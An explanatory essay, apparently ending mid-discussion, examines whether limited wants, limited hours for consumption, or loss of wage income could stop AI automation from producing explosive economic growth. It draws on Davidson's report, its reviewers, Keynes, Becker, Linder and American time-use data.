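# Can demand keep up with explosive economic growth? Limited wants, limited hours and who would buy the output

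## The objection and the accounting behind it

Explosive growth means growth in world output of 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. Some economists and AI researchers think machines that can do all human work could cause it. Most of the dispute is about supply, including whether AI can really do every job, whether new ideas get harder to find, and whether energy and land would run short. A smaller part is about demand, because even if machines could make that much, people might not want it, have the time to use it, or have the money to buy it.

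The 30 percent threshold comes from Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, made the definition stricter by requiring world output in some year to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes a quick recovery from a disaster that halves world output.

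At 30 percent a year, output doubles in a little over two and a half years. It is about 14 times larger after ten years and about 700 times larger after 25. At 3 percent, output takes about 25 years to double. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, rounded the 25-year figure up to 1,000 and compared it with American income per head today, which is about 100 times the level at which people starve. Davidson thought the comparison a little unfair, since much early progress went into feeding more people rather than feeding them better. He suggested instead that ten years of such growth would bring about as much progress as the last hundred years. Jones found a decade of 30 percent growth easier to believe than a century of it, which would multiply income by 250 billion.

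On the usual account, labour limits growth today. A richer world can buy more machines and pay for more research, but it does not get more workers, because people in rich countries have fewer children. Full automation, a state in which machines can do every productive task including building more machines, would remove that limit. Part of each year's output would go into new machines, which would do the work that people used to do, and the next year's output would be larger. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the 2023 review, argues that every key input could then grow with spending. In a rough calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu found that if the computing needed to do one worker's job costs about $15,000, growth passes 30 percent even with no new technology, provided that the economy invests about a fifth of its output. They left out the cost of robot bodies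 and based the computing cost on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a human brain performs.

People who raise the demand objection can grant all of this and still doubt that people would buy all the output. A person eats a few meals a day, sleeps in one bed and watches one film at a time, and the day has only 24 hours. They argue that if machines could make 700 times as much as today, either much of the output would go unsold or firms would foresee this and never build the machines. Some add that the people who still had unmet wants would by then have lost the wages to satisfy them. *How consumer demand could limit AI-driven growth*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, states the objection explicitly, and looser versions appear in many other places.

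### Who buys the output

National accountants sort purchases of finished output into three kinds of final demand: consumption by households, investment, and purchases by governments. A single country also has exports and imports, but for the world as a whole these cancel out. So:

world output = consumption + investment + government purchases

Inputs that firms use up, such as the flour a bakery buys, are not counted separately because the price of the bread already includes their cost.

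The equation holds by construction, so it cannot refute the objection. If a factory makes a thousand chairs and nobody wants them, accountants record the chairs as investment in inventories, and the two sides still match. Suppose consumption is 60, investment 25 and government purchases 15, and consumption stays flat while the total grows by 30 percent a year. In the first year, investment and government purchases together have to rise from 40 to 70. After ten years the total is nearly 1,400, and consumption makes up about 4 percent of it. Such an economy is arithmetically possible, so someone who thinks it could not exist needs a reason why investment and government purchases would stall too.

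The natural reason to think investment would stall too is that a machine is worth its price only because of what it will eventually help to sell. If households have stopped buying more, firms have little reason to expand. The growth models depend on investment demand more than they may seem to. Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation simply assumes that somebody buys a fifth of output as new machines and computers every year.

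The objection depends on governments not buying enough to make up for a shortfall in other demand. Davidson doubted this, at least for defence. He thought it unlikely that everyone would let spending on military technology and the control of resources shrink towards nothing, because anyone who did would lose power to those who kept spending.

### Spending shares and the growth rate

The growth rate of real GDP is a weighted average of the growth rates of individual goods. Because these goods are very different, statisticians weight each one by its share of total spending.

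real GDP growth = the sum, over all goods, of (spending share × growth in quantity)

Suppose households spend 20 percent of their money on screens and the other 80 percent on childcare. In one year, factories double their output of screens, while hours of childcare rise by 5 percent. Real GDP grows by 0.2 × 100 plus 0.8 × 5, or 24 percent. If screens made up only 2 percent of spending, the same increases would raise real GDP by 6.9 percent. With the original shares and the same growth in childcare, screen output would have to grow by 130 percent for real GDP to grow by 30 percent.

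Statistical agencies update each good's weight in real GDP growth as its share of spending changes. A good can therefore become steadily cheaper and more plentiful while counting for less and less, which is how growth in a two-good economy can slow over time. Whether real GDP is then a good measure of what an economy can produce is a separate dispute.

### Four terms for describing wants

Satiation is the point beyond which more of a good adds little or nothing for the buyer. A cook with a full jar of salt, for example, has no use for ten more. Satiation in one good is common, but satiation in all goods at once would mean that no purchase of any kind could make a person better off. That is a much stronger claim, and people arguing about demand often treat the first as if it implied the second.

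An Engel curve, named after the nineteenth-century German statistician Ernst Engel, shows how a household's spending on one good changes with its income. Spending on rice rises at low incomes, then levels off, and may fall as the family switches to meat. Spending on foreign holidays stays near zero until income is fairly high, then climbs.

Income elasticity is the percentage rise in demand for a good when income rises by one percent. If a family's income rises by 10 percent and it buys 4 percent more groceries, the income elasticity of groceries is 0.4. If it also takes 15 percent more holidays, the income elasticity of holidays is 1.5. At unchanged prices, as people get richer they devote a smaller share of their spending to goods with an elasticity below one and a larger share to goods with an elasticity above one.

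Under homothetic preferences, every income elasticity equals one, so rich and poor households divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions. A family that spends $6,000 of a $40,000 budget on groceries would spend $600,000 of a $4 million budget on them. This is unrealistic, but economists use the assumption because it lets them treat all households as one large household. It also assumes away much of the demand objection.

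### Four claims that people run together

"Demand could not keep up" can mean at least four things, and they lead to different outcomes.

The objection can mean that wants run out altogether, so that past some income nobody finds anything more worth buying. Production would then stop growing, and people would take further gains in productivity as free time. There might be a slump on the way, as firms that had been building for growth stopped building, but in the end everybody would have what they want. Income would have to be very high before this could limit growth. In his exchange with Jones, Davidson pointed out that world output is about $10,000 per person a year, while some people already consume more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to that level would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of growth at 30 percent. Jones answered that this would mostly be poor countries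 catching up, and that AI growth models shed no light on the weak property rights, corruption and conflict that usually explain why they don't. That is a fair reason to doubt that the catch-up would happen, but it isn't evidence that people would run out of wants.

A weaker and much more common claim is that wants run out good by good. People get enough food, then enough appliances, and their money moves to other things, some of which come from sectors where supply grows slowly. Producers can still sell everything they make, but the slow sectors get more weight in the growth formula, so measured growth slows towards their rate. Jones's example is farming, which fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent in advanced economies even though its productivity rose enormously. The objector then has the difficulty of saying which goods would still be slow to grow in supply after full automation,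 when machines can by definition do every productive task. Candidates include land in a good location, services whose buyers insist on a human being, and new goods that are hard to make even with machines.

Consumption also takes time, which is limited. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 5,800 waking hours a year, so today's average world output comes to roughly $1.70 per person for each waking hour. If output grew 700-fold and the population stayed the same, the figure would be about $1,200. People could consume that much only if each hour became vastly better or more expensive. A limit of this sort would slow the growth of consumption, and its effect on measured growth would depend partly on whether statisticians counted a better hour as more output. It would not by itself stop investment, and it gives no particular reason to expect a slump.

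Lastly, people may want more but lack the income to buy it. If machines do all the work, wages may shrink and income may flow to the owners of the machines, who may neither spend nor invest all of it. Firms then cannot sell all they make, so they cut production, and output falls below what the economy could produce. Of the four claims, this one leads most directly to a slump. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas calls it "demand collapse", in which automation raises what an economy could produce but lowers what it does produce. He finds that whether this happens depends largely on people's preferences. Every dollar of output that firms sell is a dollar of income to somebody, so the claim depends on who receives the income and what they do with it. A government could in principle respond with transfers, though these would not raise spending by people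 who already had all they wanted. The claims can also combine. If the owners of the machines have all they want and everyone else is broke, firms cannot sell goods that people still want.

### Where the early reports put demand

Davidson's report has an appendix that answers fourteen objections to explosive growth. None of the headings mentions demand, but the subject comes up in the discussion. In explaining why past automation did not speed up growth, Davidson notes that people who have plenty of food put little value on more of it, and that farming's share of GDP would not have fallen so much if they had wanted unlimited food. When he discusses the limits to automation, he considers people who insist on a human carer, athlete or priest, and replies that a single group without that preference could grow explosively and eventually raise the world total. In answer to the worry that human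 societies can only change so fast, he remarks that individuals can adjust to 30 percent more wealth each year "and want more". This remark is the report's most direct answer to the claim that wants run out, but he gives no evidence for it. He also assigned a probability of about 25 percent to some unanticipated bottleneck preventing explosive growth, after what he called very little research on the question. Any allowance for satiation in his estimate is presumably included in that 25 percent.

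Jones thought 30 percent growth very unlikely, mainly because of a version of the good-by-good claim. He argued that the things people want but producers are bad at supplying determine how fast the economy grows. Davidson replied that rapid growth could continue for some time before this took effect. He also distinguished the growth of human GDP from the growth of a GDP that includes what AI systems and robots consume, a distinction he wanted to develop further.

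Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine counterarguments, and again none was headed demand. The nearest concerns human-made goods, whose buyers care that a person made or performed them. The two judged it "very unlikely" that a taste for such goods would block explosive growth. They calculated that output could still rise about eightfold even if a quarter of all tasks had to stay with people and nothing else substituted well for them. The calculation uses homothetic preferences, under which doubling every quantity doubles a household's measured well-being however rich it already is. It therefore accounts for a shortage of human-made goods but not for wants that level off.

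Erdil and Besiroglu came closer to the general objection in another part of the review. A larger human population means more workers and also more consumers, so output can grow by making the same things for more people. AI workers add to the number of workers but not to the number of consumers, unless their own consumption counts. All the growth then has to come from higher consumption per person. Erdil and Besiroglu conceded that this might be harder and that the criticism had "some kernel of truth", but answered that consumption per person could still rise a long way. In most countries, they argued, raising everyone to the standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply GDP by orders of magnitude, and with enough resources it would take no new technology.

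## The case that wants are limited

The idea that people might one day have enough is much older than the debate about AI. John Maynard Keynes set it out in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Great Depression. He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought that, without major wars or a large rise in population, people might by then have solved "the economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence.

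Keynes's argument depends on dividing human needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs raises them above others. Keynes allowed that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise as everyone gets richer. But he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps much sooner than they expected, and would then prefer to devote their energy to "non-economic purposes".

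Keynes predicted that living standards would rise four- to eightfold over a century. At 30 percent growth a year, an eightfold rise would take about eight years. If wants level off near the level he expected, explosive growth would reach that limit within about a decade.

Keynes expected people to take their satisfaction as free time, and imagined three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. (Full-time employees in rich countries still work more than twice that.) In the world he imagined, people who work less also produce less, so a shortage of wants would slow growth. With full automation, machines could keep producing even if people stopped working altogether, so wants could limit growth only if the owners of the machines stopped wanting more output. Keynes did not expect everybody to stop wanting more. He thought many people would go on pursuing wealth blindly, and that it would remain reasonable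 to work for other people's prosperity after securing one's own.

Relative needs are a bigger problem for the argument that wants are limited. If families each want a larger house than their neighbours, no house is ever large enough, and machines can keep building larger ones. But if families compete for the best view of the harbour, or for paintings by a dead artist, they only bid up prices, and real output doesn't rise. So an insatiable wish for status supports growth only where people compete over things that machines can make more of.

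### Cheap light

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes a narrower argument about single goods. In a June 2025 post, which the economist Arnold Kling (2025) discussed in *AI and economic growth*, he pointed out that when productivity lowers a good's price, people have to buy proportionally more of it for the good to keep its weight in the economy. He argued that this didn't happen with light. People use perhaps 100 times as much light as in 1800, but they would have had to use 40,000 times as much. "Human demand has limits," he wrote. On those numbers, spending on light has fallen to a four-hundredth of its old level, while spending on most other things has risen.

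The figure of 100 looks like a guess, and light may be a poor example. According to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), the lighting researcher Jeff Tsao estimated that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of GDP on light for 300 years. If so, people bought more light about as fast as it got cheaper. Kling disliked the example because light was never a general-purpose technology, one that raises productivity across the whole economy. He still accepted the underlying point, saying that productivity has outrun demand in food and material goods, while demand has outrun productivity in health care and education. He thinks AI could eventually reverse this in health care and education, but he would bet that the change is at least two or three decades away.

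In an interview with Epoch AI, Garicano did not dismiss a very large acceleration despite the limits on demand, and he agreed that five or ten years of much faster growth could happen. He then described an economy in which AI provides medical and legal services free. People are much better off, and a villager in Ghana can consult a doctor, but the price of these services is zero, so price times quantity is zero too. That part of GDP, he said, "has fallen off a cliff". This is true of spending, but real GDP would still include the rise in quantity for as long as the services had a share of spending.

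Coey (2025) applies the same logic to computer code, whose contribution to growth goes to zero although people may be far richer. Computer chips have followed a similar course. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that each generation was much cheaper per unit of performance, so the industry's share of GDP stayed modest.

### Growth in a two-good economy

Two of the reviews Davidson published alongside his report, by the economists Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl, raise limits on demand. Vollrath's is the more sceptical. Asked about a world in which AI could replace people in all tasks, he put the chance of explosive growth in output at "very low. Like 0% low", and quoted the economist Alex Tabarrok: "The growth rate in heaven is zero." Davidson put the chance at more than one in three, given sufficiently advanced AI. Vollrath gave explosive growth in productivity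 a higher chance, about 20 percent, so he could imagine people becoming able to produce vastly more and choosing not to.

One of Vollrath's reasons is close to Keynes's. Suppose productivity grows by 30 percent a year and a third of the gain reaches wages. Wages then double about every seven years, so someone who starts work at 21 has a wage four times as high by 35 and could retire or work 15 hours a week. If people cut back on work and machinery enough to offset the rise in productivity, output does not grow. Vollrath put the necessary cut at 30 percent a year, but 23 percent would be enough.

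His other reason applies even if people always want more of everything. He thinks people treat broad categories of goods, such as shoes and live concerts, as complements. They want some of each, so when one category gets cheaper, they don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, and its share of spending falls. AI is bound to improve some products faster than others, so spending drifts towards the products that improve slowly, and growth slows towards their rate of improvement.

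To see how strong this effect is, suppose goods A and B each start with half of all spending. Productivity grows by 50 percent a year in A and 10 percent in B, prices fall in step, and the total amount of labour and machinery stays fixed. Growth starts at 0.5 × 50 plus 0.5 × 10, or 30 percent. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. At an elasticity of 0.5, if A becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to B, people buy only about 5 percent more A relative to B. After t years:

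spending on A ÷ spending on B = (1.1 ÷ 1.5)^(0.5 × t)

After ten years the ratio is 0.21, so A takes about 17 percent of spending and growth has fallen to about 17 percent. After twenty years A takes 4 percent of spending and growth is about 12 percent. If the goods are substitutes, the result reverses, because buyers spend more on a good when its price falls.

| Elasticity of substitution | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
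|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| 1 (shares stay constant) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1.5 (substitutes) | 30% | 43% | 48% |

Even with complements, people in this economy are not short of wants. After twenty years they buy nearly 300 times as much A as at the start, and about 13 times as much B. The economy is about 25 times larger, compared with 190 times under steady growth of 30 percent a year. Growth still averages about 17 percent a year over the two decades, which no large economy has come close to.

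The argument is much stronger if B cannot improve at all. In Vollrath's illustration, productivity grows by 100 percent a year in A and not at all in B. With equal starting shares of spending and an elasticity of 0.5, growth falls from 50 percent to 3 percent within ten years, and output never passes four times its starting level, however cheap A becomes. If B had only 5 percent of spending at the start, though, output could rise 400-fold. The limit therefore depends heavily on the initial share of spending that goes to things AI cannot make more efficiently.

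Vollrath listed the ways he could be wrong. AI might raise productivity quickly in every product, and if productivity in the slowest-improving product rose by 20 percent a year, growth would settle near 20 percent. Goods might turn out to be substitutes. Or AI might invent new kinds of product, which would attract spending and keep growth high at least for a while.

As evidence that goods are complements, he pointed to manufacturing, whose share of output has declined even though its productivity has grown much faster than that of services. People take vacations, get surgery or take classes rather than buy ten or twelve cheap refrigerators. *Baumol's Cost Disease* (2021), a book chapter on the shift to services, gives a similar account. Factory output did not fall, but it grew more slowly than output in other industries, and factory goods became cheaper relative to services.

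This is good evidence about the past, but it only partly applies to a fully automated economy. Some of the shift probably happened because people got richer, which would move spending away from goods even if relative prices didn't change. The two-good calculation leaves this out. More importantly, services improved slowly when people had to perform them, and after full automation machines could perform most of them. Vollrath doubted that AI could do much for a massage, a restaurant meal or an exercise class, and said he would not want a dinner out with his wife to be faster or more efficient. For services like these, the objection depends on what buyers want from them.

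### A ceiling on consumption

In *Comments from reviewer*, Gaggl asked how much one person could possibly consume. He imagined a world where machines do all the work, people own all the output and share it evenly, and human consumption is the only reason to produce more. Human lives are finite, so consumption in that world must have a limit. Gaggl was still friendlier to Davidson's conclusion than Vollrath was, and found explosive growth conceivable for a few decades.

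For the upper limit he took $4 billion a year, roughly the rise in Bill Gates's net worth between 2017 and 2018. He started from world output of $23,038 per person in 2017, a figure from the Penn World Table, a database that compares incomes across countries. The time needed at 30 percent a year is then:

years = ln(4,000,000,000 ÷ 23,038) ÷ ln(1.3) = 12.06 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 46

Reaching the limit would take a little under 50 years if the population doubled to 15 billion, a common estimate of how many people the Earth can support, and about 56 years if it grew to 100 billion. At 2 percent growth, the same calculations give 600 to 800 years, so Gaggl regarded the limit as irrelevant to ordinary growth but a serious matter for explosive growth. He asked what the point of further AI research would be once everyone had reached the limit.

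The $4 billion leaves out what Gates consumed that year, because a person's net worth rises by whatever income he has neither spent nor given away, plus any gain in the value of what he already owns. Vollrath made a related point about Jeff Bezos, who he thought put most of his income into further investments.

Correcting the number changes the date fairly little, because at 30 percent growth a tenfold change in the ceiling moves it by about nine years. The world would reach a ceiling of $1 million per person a year in about 14 years and one of $100 million in about 32. Starting from Davidson's figure of $10,000 per person adds only three years. So if consumption has a ceiling, 30 percent growth would reach it within decades on almost any assumption.

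Today's billionaires can only buy what exists, so it is harder to tell from their spending whether wants have a limit. Even the richest person in 1900 could not buy a course of antibiotics. Davidson made a similar point in reply, suggesting that research would keep improving technology, and so consumption, without using more resources, and that growth could therefore last longer than 46 years. Gaggl agreed that it might, for many reasons. He added that people who had enough might start to want more variety instead, in which case innovation and happiness could keep rising while output per person stagnated. Whether output would stagnate depends on how statisticians value the new varieties.

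### The exchange between Davidson and Vollrath

Davidson told Vollrath that limits on demand made 30 percent growth less likely but did not rule it out. His main argument was that poorer countries could catch up. Average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so bringing everyone up to the American level would multiply world output by six, which would take about seven years at 30 percent growth. As in his exchange with Jones, he also pointed to the very rich. Raising everyone to incomes like theirs, 10 to 1,000 times the American average, would multiply world output by 60 to 6,000, which would take roughly 16 to 33 years.

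Vollrath accepted the argument about poor countries. He wrote that the effects of demand might be small in practice, since billions of people have yet to acquire the durable goods that people in rich countries own. He added that at 30 percent growth everyone would soon be rich enough for these effects to matter, but then allowed that this might be 100 years away. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because at that rate a sixfold rise takes seven years and even a 6,000-fold rise takes about 33.

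He rejected the comparison with billionaires. He guessed that Bezos had about 60,000 times his wealth, but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. The things Bezos did buy were probably inefficient by design, like a bespoke suit made from yarn that Peruvian villagers had spun by hand. If everyone bought such things, productivity would grow slowly. This puzzled Davidson, because if everyone consumed what Bezos consumes, average consumption would surely have risen enormously.

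Vollrath answered with an example. Suppose 99 people each consume one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make, and Bezos consumes 10,000 units that take two inputs each. The economy makes 10,099 goods from 20,099 inputs, slightly more than half a good per input. If all 100 people consumed as much as Bezos, it would make a million goods from two million inputs, exactly half a good per input, so productivity would be slightly lower.

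But output has risen 99-fold, and explosive growth means growth in output. The example counts against Davidson only if the economy cannot supply a hundred times as many inputs. It can't when the inputs are workers, but after full automation most inputs are machines, which the economy can build. The suit remains a problem if its buyers insist that people make it, because, as Vollrath argued, nobody can mass-produce a bespoke suit.

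Vollrath also became less definite about where growth would stop. He was sure that productivity would "max out" eventually, but he did not know whether that would be at 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level, and he thought it could take decades or centuries. At 30 percent a year, even a thousandfold rise takes only about 26 years. If limited demand only began to slow growth near that level, the explosive growth to which he had given almost no chance could still happen. His low estimate makes more sense if the drag from limited demand builds up from the beginning, as it does in the two-good economy.

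Davidson then asked about robots that could mine raw materials and build factories to make more robots. People might stop making them once their immediate needs were met, or might make enormous numbers to do medical research. Vollrath agreed that health could be an exception: "I always want more health, but I won't always want more butlers." He conceded a similar point about defence, where rival countries may spend more as weapons become cheaper. Even an endless demand for health does not guarantee fast growth, because spending would move towards health and growth would come to depend on how quickly machines could improve it. If medical progress were slow even with a vast number of robot researchers, health would be good B in the two-good economy.

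They ended by discussing a world in which nobody needs to work. Davidson pointed out that if robots replaced workers, people could take as much leisure as they liked without reducing output, which would grow in proportion to the stock of machines. Vollrath thought this was probably right eventually, but replied that people might at some point choose to stop adding machines. "How many robot servants can one family use?" he asked. He said he meant people's preferences for things, not demand in the business-cycle sense. The economy would stop growing because its owners were content with its size, with no slump or unsold goods.

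That would hold back world growth only if nearly all the owners felt the same way. Davidson's argument about a single group that does not insist on human workers also applies to a group that never has enough. If most families stopped at three robot servants and a few kept reinvesting everything they earned, those few would eventually own most of the machines, and their wants would set the growth rate.

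## The case that time to consume is limited

Even a family that never tires of buying has only 24 hours a day to use what it buys. This version of the objection requires only that enjoying most goods takes time and that time does not grow with output, so it does not depend on wants running out.

The American economist Gary Becker made time part of the ordinary theory of the consumer. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, described a household as a kind of small factory, which combines the goods it buys with its own hours to make the things it really wants. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and an evening of the playgoer's life. Sleeping takes a bed, a house and a night. Since the playgoer could have spent the evening earning money, the ticket is only part of what the play costs:

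full cost of an activity = price of the goods + (hours it takes × hourly wage)

Suppose someone earns $30 an hour. Counting her time at that wage, a two-hour play with a $50 ticket costs her $110, and a $50 bottle of wine that takes half an hour to drink costs $65. If her pay doubles, the play costs $170 and the wine $80. The play has become 55 percent more expensive and the wine only 23 percent, though the ticket and bottle prices are the same. Becker concluded that, leaving aside the effect of being richer, higher pay moves people away from pastimes that take a lot of time and towards those that use a lot of goods. It also makes them work more. But being richer is a reason to work less, and he could not determine from theory alone which effect would be larger.

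Over the long run, the second effect has been slightly stronger. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), the economists Timo Boppart and Per Krusell found that working hours in the United States and other countries have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, a rate that would halve them in about 150 years.

In Becker's model, a household has limited money and limited time. He could combine the two limits because people can turn time into money by working longer. With full automation, people could no longer do that. If nobody will pay for human work, all income comes from owning things. A person's income could then grow by 30 percent a year while her day stayed the same length.

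### Goods multiply and hours do not

In *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970), the Swedish economist Staffan Linder examined how growing wealth and fixed time affect everyday life, an idea he traced to a short 1958 paper by the British economist Roy Harrod. Linder argued that as an hour of work yields more, people try to get more out of an hour of leisure too, by adding goods. Godbey's 2003 review, also titled *The Harried Leisure Class*, lists three ways they do this: consuming faster, buying more expensive versions, or doing several things at once. People spend less time on pastimes that goods cannot speed up or enrich, such as singing and political debate.

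Linder expected people to feel rushed whatever hours they worked. Godbey makes this point to correct the common reading that Linder predicted longer working hours. Linder also expected people to think less before each purchase, and to repair less and throw away more, because an hour of mending costs an hour's pay. In a passage quoted in A Book in Five Minutes' *The Harried Leisure Class*, he called "total affluence" a logical fallacy, because being rich in goods makes people poor in time.

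William Baumol, the economist behind the cost disease, turned this into a theorem. His *Income and Substitution Effects in the Linder Theorem* (1973) held that rising productivity lowers demand for things that take a lot of time to consume. *The Harried Leisure Class* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, compares Baumol's own theorem, about the cost of producing things, with Linder's, about the cost of consuming them. The post's examples include fast food, films on demand and eating in front of the television.

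Baumol's version goes too far. He claimed that when wages rise, and leaving aside the effect of being richer, people consume less of anything that takes more hours per dollar than their other purchases do on average. Atkinson and Stern (1979), in *A Note on the Allocation of Time*, proved that this is true with two activities but can fail with three. Their example is a large, expensive meal followed by a long walk. The walk takes hours and costs nothing, so by Baumol's rule a pay rise should reduce it. But the pay rise also makes the meal cheaper relative to slower pleasures, and someone who eats more big meals may take more walks. This makes the problem slightly worse for explosive growth, because if expensive pleasures lead people to spend more time on cheap ones, average spending per hour rises more slowly than the price of the expensive pleasures.

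Hirschman (1973), in *An Alternative Explanation of Contemporary Harriedness*, was uneasy with Linder's account of why people feel rushed and offered another. Their disagreement matters little here, because people's hours are limited whether or not they feel rushed.

A more serious question is whether Linder's argument still holds if paid work ends, since both Becker and Baumol valued an hour by the wage it could have earned. Marginal Revolution suggests that if the value of time fell, people might go back to long meals. That is plausible for people who lost their wages and had little other income. But time would become more valuable for someone whose income from machines keeps growing. Atkinson and Stern define the value of time as what one more hour is worth to a person, divided by what one more dollar is worth to her. This ratio rises as she gets more dollars but no more hours, whether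 or not she earns a wage.

### What an hour would have to cost

Richard Zeckhauser, an American economist, took the emphasis on time furthest. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility*, argued that people's welfare depends only on how they spend their time, and that goods matter because they change what the time is like. On that view the natural unit of consumption is the hour:

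consumption = hours available for consuming × spending per hour

This is an identity, like the one for final demand, so it cannot settle anything by itself. But it implies that if consumption grows by 30 percent a year and hours do not, spending per hour has to grow by 30 percent a year.

Ending paid work would give people more time to consume, but only once. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has 112 waking hours a week. If work now leaves her 80 of them, stopping work would multiply her free time by 1.4. Consumption growing at 30 percent a year would increase by the same factor in about 15 months.

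After that, spending can grow only if people spend more per hour. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita* puts US consumption at $61,285 per person in 2025. Over 5,840 waking hours a year, that is about $10.50 an hour. The table shows what happens if consumption grows by 30 percent a year, in 2025 prices.

| Years of growth | Consumption per person per year | Per waking hour |
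|---|---|---|
| 0 | $61,000 | $10.50 |
| 5 | $228,000 | $39 |
| 10 | $845,000 | $145 |
| 15 | $3.1 million | $540 |
| 20 | $11.6 million | $2,000 |
| 25 | $43 million | $7,400 |

The 16-hour day slightly overstates waking time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that Americans aged 15 and over slept for an average of 9.03 hours a day in 2025, which leaves about 5,460 waking hours a year and raises today's figure to $11.20. The difference does not affect anything that follows.

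Many Americans already live at the five-year level, and a small number at the ten-year level. At the 25-year level, each person would have to consume the equivalent of a chartered private jet, at around $7,400 an hour, for every waking hour of the year. Each would need a separate jet, because a family of four flying together would cut the cost per person to a quarter. Sharing therefore makes the money harder to spend. Gaggl took $4 billion a year as the most a person could consume, which is about $685,000 per waking hour. Growth of 30 percent would reach that level in about 46 years.

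If machines cut the cost of a flight to a hundredth of what it is now but people flew no more than before, their real consumption of flights would stay the same.

### Stretching the hours

People can try to get more out of a day, and time-use surveys give some idea of how much room there is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) is based on about 6,100 telephone interviews in 2025. Interviewers asked one person per household what they had done the day before, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The interviews stopped for six weeks during the federal shutdown, so October and early November are mostly missing.

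Paid work took an average of 3.0 hours a day, which looks low because the average includes weekends, students and retired people. Household activities such as cooking and cleaning took 2.0 hours. After sleep, paid work and housework, the average person has about 70 hours a week left, some of which goes on meals, washing and looking after children. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

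| Change | Hours a week | Multiple of today | Growth at 30% that it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 1 | none |
| No paid work | 91 | 1.3 | 1 year |
| No housework | 105 | 1.5 | 19 months |
| No sleep | 168 | 2.4 | 3.3 years |
| Always two activities at once | 336 | 4.8 | 6 years |
| Everything at double speed | 672 | 9.6 | 8.6 years |

Machines would most obviously bring the first two changes, and past experience suggests that people would use the freed time for leisure. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007), Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst compared five American time-use surveys from 1965 to 2003, adjusting for changes in the population. Men's leisure rose by roughly six to nine hours a week, mainly because they did less paid work, and women's by roughly four to eight hours, mainly because they did less housework. These gains are large compared with the 36 hours of weekly leisure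 Americans reported in 2025. But they took 38 years, and at 30 percent growth, ending all paid work and housework would let consumption keep up with output for only a year and a half.

Services that save time can also take time to manage. Marginal Revolution points out that as educated women's time became more valuable, couples replaced it with day care, cleaners and paid transport, which they then had to coordinate. When a child is sick or the car breaks down, they now have to rearrange their schedules, whereas a parent at home would once have handled the problem. Machines that could do every job could presumably do the coordinating and the shopping too.

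Leisure researchers call doing several things at once "time deepening". The German sociologist Erwin Scheuch coined the term after a twelve-country diary study in 1965, whose trial interviews suggested that educated people in industrial societies were the most likely to overlap their activities. Godbey gives the example of a traveller who eats, drinks, does a tax return and watches a film on the same flight. The American survey cannot show how common this is today, because childcare is the only secondary activity its interviewers record. Adults living with a child under 13 had a child in their care for 5.1 hours a day while mainly doing something else. So people already overlap their activities a good deal, and the doubling in the table is generous.

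Speeding up experiences has the same problem. People can play a recorded lecture at double speed or choose squash over tennis because a match is shorter, but Linder thought hurrying made everything from eating to sex less enjoyable. Living without sleep and at double speed is not possible for now, and even with both, the final gain in the table is less than tenfold. Output would be about 700 times larger after 25 years, so spending per effective hour of consumption would still have to rise more than 70-fold.

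Longer lives would also add hours for consumption, but slowly. If people lived twice as long and had as many children as now, the population would eventually double. A doubling over 80 years is less than 1 percent growth a year.

### Making each hour dearer

Most of the growth would therefore have to come from better or more lavish consumption in each hour. As some precedent, Marginal Revolution notes that American real GDP per person has doubled since the early 1980s, while the day has stayed at 24 hours. People found ways to consume about twice as much per hour. But that took about four decades, and at 30 percent annual growth they would have to do it again every two years and eight months.

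The way Americans spend their leisure doesn't suggest that they are short of time to consume. Television took 2.6 hours a day in 2025, half of all leisure. A viewer who pays $100 a month for it gets entertainment at about $1.30 an hour. Marginal Revolution treats watching at home as a way to save time, since it replaces a trip to a theatre. But by Baumol's measure, the hours needed to consume a dollar's worth, television is one of the most time-intensive pastimes, and by his rule it should have lost ground as people got richer. Playing a game one already owns also costs almost nothing per hour, and time spent on games and leisure computing rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, while time spent socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes.

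The survey groups leisure by activity, not product, so time spent chatting with an AI system for fun probably counts as leisure computing. That whole category, which includes games and social media, averages 37 minutes a day, so AI products cannot yet take up much of the average person's day. If their use grows, it could raise or lower spending per hour. A conversation with a chatbot costs its user little, but a virtual world generated for one person and updated as she moves through it could use a very large amount of computing.

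An hour can also become much better without costing more. In *Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow applied Becker's idea to the internet. Americans spent about 0.2 percent of their consumption budgets on internet access in 2004, but about a tenth of their leisure time online. Goolsbee and Klenow counted each hour online as costing the user an hour's wage. Better-paid subscribers spent less time online, and the economists used the size of that difference to estimate how strongly people respond to the cost. They put the benefit of the internet at around 2 percent of full income (roughly what a household could earn if it spent all its time working), or several thousand dollars per user. Gains like this make people better off while using little of their money.

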